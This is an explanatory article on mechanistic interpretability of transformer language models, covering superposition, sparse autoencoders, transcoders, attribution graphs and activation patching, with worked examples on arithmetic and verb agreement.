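# How activation pathways through transformer models vary with context, and how to identify them

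## Pathways, features and where context enters

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a long vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the model gets from the prompt to those scores. Much recent work in the field uses *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on few inputs and often match a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Polish surnames. Researchers can ablate a feature (remove it, usually by setting it to zero) or steer with it (strengthen or weaken it while the model runs). In practice, they need to know whether such an intervention will have the same result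 on every prompt.

Recent evidence suggests that removing a feature usually doesn't move a model's logits in the same direction in every context. Context here means everything in the input that surrounds the position under study, including the instruction and the earlier tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in up to 64 different contexts and checked whether the logits always moved in the same direction. For features involved in recalling which country a city belongs to, they did for 5 of 7,715 features in one feature dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in a second and 6 of 1,750 in a third. For features that are active when the model copies or looks up something from earlier in the prompt, they did in 3 of 239 cases.

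These counts come from one layer of one small model, and they don't show that all the remaining features behave erratically. Depending on the dictionary, between 14 and 36 per cent of the country features had effects that lay at least roughly along a few directions, and a large share of the rest fitted none of the available patterns. But features that push the output the same way wherever they appear seem to be the exception. Knowing the parts of a transformer, and which of them respond to the prompt, helps explain why.

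### The residual stream and what writes to it

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token), and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have written. It does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer writes the opposite, so a feature in layer 3 can act directly on layer 20.

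Two kinds of component write to the stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The shares are positive and add up to one, and $j$ runs over the earlier positions and $i$ itself. The matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what the head picks up and how it writes it down at the destination. Training fixes that matrix once and for all, while the model computes the attention pattern $A$ afresh on every prompt. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable: where a head moves information from is one matter, and what it moves is another. If two positions give the same token the same share of attention, the head delivers the same thing to both.

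An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector that it adds to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the block's neurons. The activation function works roughly as a switch, because a neuron with a strongly negative input contributes almost nothing.

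That switch makes pathways much harder to trace. In a transformer with attention heads and no MLP blocks, holding the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens (setting normalisation aside). The computation is then a sum of separate paths, each of which can be studied alone. MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, prevent this decomposition because applying a nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the results.

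### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in an MLP block respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for describing the block. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Models are under pressure to do this because each MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

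Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment they made up 20 features of decreasing importance, squeezed them into 5 dimensions with a matrix $W$, and trained the network to recover them as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular to the rest, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways. A version without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

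A high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. But when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap slightly with it look slightly active too, which is called *interference*. A network can tolerate this interference if features are rare, because two overlapping features will seldom be active together, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU removes small amounts of noise. These findings come from toy networks and synthetic data. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one, and the standard tools for finding features assume it. Superposition also makes features subtly dependent on context, because how cleanly a later layer can read a feature depends on what else is active at the same position.

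### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, and each input uses only a few of them, one can try to recover them by training a second network on the model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this in two steps. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the encoder, which determines how active feature $i$ is, as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

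and the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the active features, as

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i .$$

Here $W^{dec}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A pathway made of SAE features leaves out whatever the SAE does not reconstruct.

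An SAE describes what is in the residual stream at one point, but it shows much less about how an MLP block turns one set of features into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose that on one prompt, a feature for Polish last names before the MLP block is important for activating some feature after it. That prompt alone can't show whether English last names would have worked just as well, or whether the later feature stays inactive on other prompts where the Polish feature is active, because the strength of the connection depends on thousands of neurons whose responses change with the input.

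Their remedy is the *transcoder*. It has the same form as an SAE:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\, z(x) + b_{dec}$$

What differs is the training target. An SAE tries to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and tries to reproduce the block's *output*, by minimising $\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$. The last term is again a penalty that keeps few features active. With transcoders standing in for the MLP blocks, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $i'$ at the same position becomes a simple product,

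$$z_i(x) \times \left( d_i \cdot e_{i'} \right)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction the earlier feature writes and $e_{i'}$ the direction the later feature reads. The first factor changes from prompt to prompt. The second, an example of a *virtual weight*, depends only on trained weights and is the same everywhere.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. But a transcoder only imitates the MLP block, and could in principle produce the right output by a different mechanism. Ordinary MLP neurons are another possible unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that these neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, which removes one reason for training a separate dictionary.

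### How one feature influences another

A *pathway* is a chain of features or components that carries information from the input to a later feature or to the output, and a *circuit* is the set of pathways that together account for some behaviour. Each link in a pathway is an influence of one feature on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which uses cross-layer transcoders (a variant whose features write to several later layers), divides these influences into three kinds. In *residual-direct* influence, the source feature writes to the residual stream and the target feature reads what it wrote at the same position. In *attention-direct* influence, one or more attention heads carry what the source wrote, usually to a different position, before the target reads it. In *indirect* influence, the source changes an intermediate feature, which in turn changes the target.

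All three appear in a case Dunefsky and colleagues worked out in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They picked a transcoder feature at random and tried to use its connections to infer what it responds to, without looking at any text that activates it. On one input where it fired strongly, two semicolon features contributed at the feature's own position. A middle-layer feature also contributed there, and its strongest weights from the first layer came from the same two semicolon features, so it was an intermediate step. Attention heads also brought in a year from the previous token, a surname from the token before that, and an opening bracket from further back. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. When they then looked at the text that activates it, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

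A semicolon in ordinary prose would presumably have activated the same two first-layer features and had the same direct effect on the target, but attention would not have supplied information from the surname and the year.

### Four places where context enters

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, leaving intermediate features aside, the part of the target's input that comes from the source is

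$$a_s \left( w_{direct} + \sum_h A^h\, w_h \right)$$

with $a_s$ for the source's activation, $w_{direct}$ for the direct weight between the two features (zero if they sit at different positions), $A^h$ for the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's, and $w_h$ for the weight of the connection through that head. The form follows the expansion that Elhage and colleagues give in their 2021 framework for the inputs to an MLP block. Once training is over, the $w$ terms never change.

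The source's activation $a_s$ varies with context. If the source is inactive in some context, ablating it there has no effect, and steering with it adds something the model had not computed. When the source is active, doubling $a_s$ doubles its contribution.

Attention also varies with context. A head with a large weight $w_h$ transmits almost nothing from a position it barely attends to. Because a head's attention shares add up to one, a new token elsewhere in the prompt can weaken a connection by taking some of the head's attention, even if that token is unrelated to the source and the target.

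Context also affects which nonlinear units are active. The target has an activation threshold, so the same contribution may activate it in one context but not in another where other features contribute less. Every intermediate feature on an indirect pathway also has a threshold, and an inactive one blocks all effects that would have passed through it.

Normalisation is the easiest to overlook. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it. In layer normalisation, the classic form, the model subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies learned weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the whole stream at that position and scales all the paths through that point by the same factor, so a large feature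 with no connection to the target can still weaken every input the target receives.

This explains the results from Gemma-2-2B. When Hoang and colleagues ablated a feature, the immediate change to the activation vector was $-z_j W_j$, the negative of the feature's activation times its direction. Only the size of this change varied between prompts, not its direction. The other differences between prompts arose afterwards, as the change passed through later attention layers, MLP blocks and normalisation.

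### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much one of these factors can matter by itself. A source feature has activation 2 and a direct weight of 0.5 to a target at the same position. A head can attend to the same position it writes to, and here one that can attend to the source's position adds a weight of 1.0 times its attention. The target fires when its input exceeds 1.5. Only the attention differs between two contexts, while the source, the weights and the threshold stay the same.

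| | Attention 0.9 | Attention 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution (2 × 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Contribution through the head (2 × 1.0 × attention) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Total input to the target | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Target | fires | silent |
| Target after ablating the source | silent | silent |

The direct connection contributes 1.0 to the target in both contexts, but ablating the source switches the target off in the first and changes nothing in the second. Someone who tested only the second context would wrongly conclude that the two features are unrelated.

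Amplifying the source's activation from 2 to 4 in the second context raises the target's input to 2.4, which is enough to make it fire. In the first context, the target is already active, and the same intervention only makes it more active. Amplification therefore changes whether the target fires in the low-attention context, while ablation does so in the high-attention context.

Other features also affect whether the target fires. If one of them adds 2.0 to the target's input in both contexts, the inputs become 4.8 and 3.2, and the target fires in both. Ablating the source then weakens the target but doesn't silence it in either context. Normalisation could instead prevent the target from firing. If large unrelated features in the first context double the factor by which the model divides the stream before the target reads it, the input falls from 2.8 to 1.4 and the target stays silent despite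 the high attention.

The example also makes the simplifying assumption that removing the source leaves attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues make the same simplification in their experiments by holding attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. In a model running freely, the source may help determine where the head attends, in which case removing it would also change the attention.

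### Same parts, same signals, same effect

The claim that a pathway "generalises" across prompts can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One way for two prompts to share a pathway is for the same features and components to matter on both. How much overlap there is depends on the size of the parts being compared. The same attention head may matter on two prompts that have few active features in common, so comparing heads can show a stable pathway where comparing features shows a changing one.

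Another is that those parts carry the same signals. A head that copies words from earlier in the prompt uses the same weights, and perhaps a very similar attention pattern, to copy "apple" as to copy "car", but it writes a different signal to the residual stream each time. In the worked example, the source sends the same signal in both contexts, but the head delivers 1.8 in one and 0.2 in the other.

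The last claim is that the parts have the same effect on later computation across contexts. Anyone planning to ablate or steer with a feature most needs to know whether this is true, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. In the worked example, the source is equally active in both contexts, but removing it affects the target in only one.

The Gemma-2-2B experiments include a real case of the same split. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to spot the triggers among other words and give the right label. Hoang and colleagues found nine features, in one of their three SAEs, that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples. Removing all nine at once cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The nine features therefore matter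 to the task, and they are very stable by the test of shared parts. But none of them moved the logits in a consistent direction. The researchers' explanation for such features is that the right answer changes from prompt to prompt, so a feature that helps to produce it has to raise a different token each time.

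## Tracing the pathway on a single prompt

Researchers have to trace a pathway on a single prompt before they can compare pathways across prompts. The pathway they find depends heavily on which components they divide the model into. The same computation can appear as a handful of attention heads, a few hundred neurons or a few dozen features, and a pathway that looks stable in one of these descriptions may not in another.

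### Choosing the unit

Whole components are the coarsest option. A model has few enough attention heads and MLP blocks that a researcher can test each one directly, with no extra training. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that a component does many unrelated things across different texts. A researcher who knows that the MLP block in layer 9 mattered on some prompt therefore still knows little about what it contributed.

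Neurons are much finer units and also come with the model. For several years most researchers considered them poor units because of superposition, and comparisons with SAE features seemed to support this. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of units that could reproduce a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Accounting for half of the behaviour with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

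Much of that gap came from the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including the coordinates of an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers between the block's two matrix multiplications. The activation function acts on each of these numbers separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful directions with them. On the same verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, switching to these neurons made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better way of scoring the neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

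The case for neurons became much broader in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition is the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. In many current models a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. By this count, roughly 90 per cent of the sides in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. On this account, most apparent mixtures grew from a single starting point during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself",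 which doesn't contain "iy".

A month later, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although the prompts seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. For tracing pathways, a neuron's output is arguably more useful than its inputs, because the neuron can affect later parts of the model only through what it writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector",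 meaning that it always writes along one fixed direction and context determines how much.

A pathway can involve many neurons even when each one is interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, even though the share needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

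Unlike neurons, learned features have to be trained separately, and they miss whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, but they tend to give fewer units that are easier to label. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored better than neurons on every measure they tried. However, their neuron baseline kept only activations above a threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team never ran its own gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons. It is therefore unclear how much transcoders improve on that simpler alternative.

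Transcoders suit tracing better than SAEs because they replace the MLP blocks, so researchers can calculate the links between features exactly instead of estimating them.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues built their tracing method around *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in one of these reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to reconstruct the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features at that layer are

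$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then draws on the features of all layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

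$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ contains everything feature $i$ writes to any layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are chosen in advance. Because $\tanh$ levels off at one, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mostly discourages many features from being active at once.

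Letting features write to several layers shortens the pathways. The residual stream tends to grow as it passes through a model, and normalisation shrinks older information relative to newer, so a model has to write information repeatedly to keep it readable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

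The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it can omit steps the model really takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show that exchange. If the original model also works that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

The largest transcoder the researchers trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. They estimate that training on one Nvidia H100 processor would take about 210 hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. A trained transcoder can be reused on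 any number of prompts.

### From an imperfect copy to an exact one

The next step is to run the model with the transcoder's reconstructions in place of its MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues tested this *replacement model* on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that trivial predictions wouldn't inflate the score. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers and compound.

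The copy gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it a weak basis for explaining any particular answer. So for each prompt they study, the researchers build a *local replacement model*, which differs from the general one in two ways.

The local replacement model takes its attention patterns and normalisation denominators from a run of the original model on the same prompt, and holds them constant. Attention heads still carry information between positions, but changing a feature no longer changes where they attend.

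They then measure what the transcoder missed. At every layer and token position, the error is

$$\epsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

and adding it back as a constant makes the reconstruction equal to the true MLP output. All later activations and the final logits then match the original exactly.

The two models' outputs match by construction, so their agreement isn't evidence that the models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is exact at that point but may diverge farther away. Finding out how quickly it diverges requires interventions on the original model.

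### Edges and pruning

An *attribution graph* lays out the computation of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The source's activation is $a_s$, and the local weight is

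$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}$$

The first factor in the sum is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, the last factor is the direction the target reads, and $J_\ell$ combines every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Since $J_\ell$ contains the attention patterns recorded on this prompt, the local weight can change from one prompt to the next. The only part that is the same in every context is the virtual weight, which comes from the direct path along the residual stream at a single position.

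With everything between features now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

This makes the edges easy to interpret. If a feature receives an input of 5 and an edge from an earlier feature has strength 2, that earlier feature supplied 2 of the 5 directly. One backward pass through the model, starting at the target, gives all of the target's incoming edges. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal came from.

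Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of them negligible. To find the ones that matter, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

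If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, and the second supplies 60 per cent of the input to the output token, the first has an influence of 0.3 on the token through that path. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keeps those that account for 80 per cent of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and the graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

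The choice of threshold is subjective. The table below illustrates this with a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for.

| Influence retained when choosing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Expanding the graph from 27 nodes to 236 improves completeness by half. The small graph is enough to show the main pathway, but a feature's absence from it is weak evidence that the feature played no part.

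Researchers usually simplify the graph further by hand. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into a single *supernode* because only the word's initial D matters here and all three have positive edges to the same later features. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so the simplified diagrams in published work partly reflect human judgement.

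Anyone can now produce such graphs for open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library released by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) that runs the procedure on models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already holds 95 per cent of the probability.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test of the method because researchers can list every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it arrived at 95. To label the features, they plotted each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these plots, a feature that depends on the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid.

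The graph has parallel pathways that begin at the same two numbers. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. On another, features for the rough size of the numbers lead to a feature for sums of around 92. A third pathway, of intermediate precision, narrows the estimate. The pathways meet near the end in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the correct answer. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

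The "6 plus 9" features act like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like them. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, one from each number. If $p(x, y)$ is the input to some feature when the model adds $x$ and $y$, then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature that fires whenever the total is 5 would need to exceed its threshold on both 1+4 and 2+3. But it would then also exceed the threshold on 1+3 or 2+4, which have the wrong totals. So no feature can go from the separate numbers to their sum in one step. An intermediate layer of features for particular combinations solves the problem.

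To check that the pathways were separate, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original activation, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, keeping the nine in the tens place. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the magnitude pathway but did not affect the last digit.

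The experiment supports the split between last digit and magnitude, but it doesn't explain which wrong digit appears. If the 8 appeared because only the features for 9 were left and 9+9 ends in 8, then suppressing "ends in 9" instead should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2. The model answered 91.

The example also shows how a feature can be mislabeled. Before they had the plots, the researchers mistook one of the "6 plus 9" features for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because a 5 tended to follow the ordinary text that activated it. Similar mistakes are harder to catch for features connected with refusals or unknown people, because nobody can plot every possible input.

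### Comparing a clean and a corrupted prompt

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, so it omits features that matter because they stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression helps explain why the model answers confidently about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

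An older family of methods starts from such pairs. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in some controlled way, then repeats the clean run with one activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. The effect of a unit $a$ on some measure $m$ of the output is

$$IE = m\left(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})\right) - m\left(x_{clean}\right)$$

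If the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the corrupted one is "The teachers", $m$ might be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If patching one attention head's output raises $m$ a lot, that head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Patching changes activations in the original model, and everything downstream, including attention, can respond to the change.

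Each unit needs a run of its own, which is affordable for a few hundred heads but not for millions of features. *Attribution patching* approximates the effect from the slope of $m$ at the clean activation:

$$\widehat{IE}_{atp} = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{clean}} \cdot \left(a_{patch} - a_{clean}\right)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit at once. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the clean value and the patched one. Suppose an output is 0 until $a$ reaches 1 and equals $a - 1$ after that. If $a$ is 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 2. But the slope at the clean value is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 and leaves the unit out of the circuit.

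Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{IE}_{ig} = \frac{1}{N} \left( \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \,\big|_{\alpha a_{clean} + (1-\alpha) a_{patch}} \right) \cdot \left(a_{patch} - a_{clean}\right)$$

Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points. In the example, the slope is one at seven of them and zero at the other three, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, close to the true value of 2.

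In 2024, Michael Hanna and others applied the idea to connections in edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It scores an edge by multiplying the difference in the source component's output between the two prompts by the slope of $m$ with respect to the target component's input. It averages that slope over points between the two prompts' embeddings, so each step changes the whole run rather than one activation.

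RelP, the scoring method Arora and colleagues used for their neuron results, improves on a raw gradient without averaging. It freezes attention and normalisation much as the local replacement model does, and holds each activation function's scaling at its value on the prompt. It needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needs ten, and it gave more faithful circuits in almost all their tests. It also works on a single prompt, so it can be used to build something like an attribution graph without a transcoder. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers chose 23 with especially clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer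 transcoder.

### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks and colleagues combine gradient-based patching with SAEs in a method called *sparse feature circuits*. They split the outputs of each attention layer and MLP block, and the residual stream between them, into SAE features plus an error term. They score every feature and error term with integrated gradients, average the scores over many pairs of prompts, and drop the features and error terms that score below a threshold. They then score the connections between the rest in a similar way.

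After an opening such as "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb has to agree with "girls" rather than the nearer "teacher". The method found two routes for this agreement in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In one, features that detect the number of the main subject directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that mark where the relative clause begins and ends help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track its number.

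These circuits were kept small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each reproduced only about a fifth of the model's behaviour. Larger circuits scored much better, but their scores depend partly on error terms. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, so the circuits depend partly on information outside the labelled features.

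### Which method suits which question

An attribution graph is the natural starting point for investigating a single puzzling output with no theory about its cause. It requires no second prompt, and its edges are exact for the local replacement model. But it requires a transcoder for the model being studied, and it doesn't show why each attention head attended where it did. If the reasons for those attention patterns are likely to be the interesting part, patching in the original model is safer.

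Patching works best when the question is already a contrast, such as why the model predicted "are" rather than "is". The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the circuit can contain, because a unit with the same activation on both prompts scores zero even if the model's output depends heavily on it. For instance, comparing 36+59 with 37+59 would miss any feature that is equally active on all sums, whereas an attribution graph would show it.

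A researcher can patch a few hundred components one at a time, so there is little reason to approximate at that scale. EAP-IG becomes useful for connections between components, which number in the tens of thousands even in GPT-2 small. Sparse feature circuits suit a well-defined task with many matched examples, in a model that already has SAEs. The method averages over examples, so a feature that is crucial on a few prompts but inactive on the rest can fall below the threshold. This is a serious drawback for studying how pathways vary. Neurons are the practical choice when no feature dictionary exists, or when following a model through training, where each checkpoint would need a new dictionary.

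The most important candidates from a gradient search are worth patching properly, whatever the unit. A recent study of grammar found that relying on gradients alone produced errors in both directions.

### Grammatical number as a test case

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used SAEs to study how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They first used a gradient search to select the 60 features with the largest estimated effects. On sentences like "The man in the park", the search found three features in the first MLP block that lead the model to produce plural verbs when activated on a singular noun. On sentences where the relevant noun is inside a relative clause, it found only one of the three. Yet patching the other two at realistic strength also had a strong effect on these sentences. Comparing the gradient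 results alone would therefore have overstated how much the pathway changed between the two sentence types.

They therefore looked instead for features whose activations barely overlapped between matched singular and plural sentences, then patched those features at full strength and measured the model's preference across 367 pairs of verb forms. Using many verbs matters because a single pair such as "has" and "have" mixes number with tense, so a feature that raises both forms might have more to do with the perfect tense than with agreement.

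Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. Editing the singular features worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, much as English nouns add an "s" for the plural and nothing for the singular. Experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

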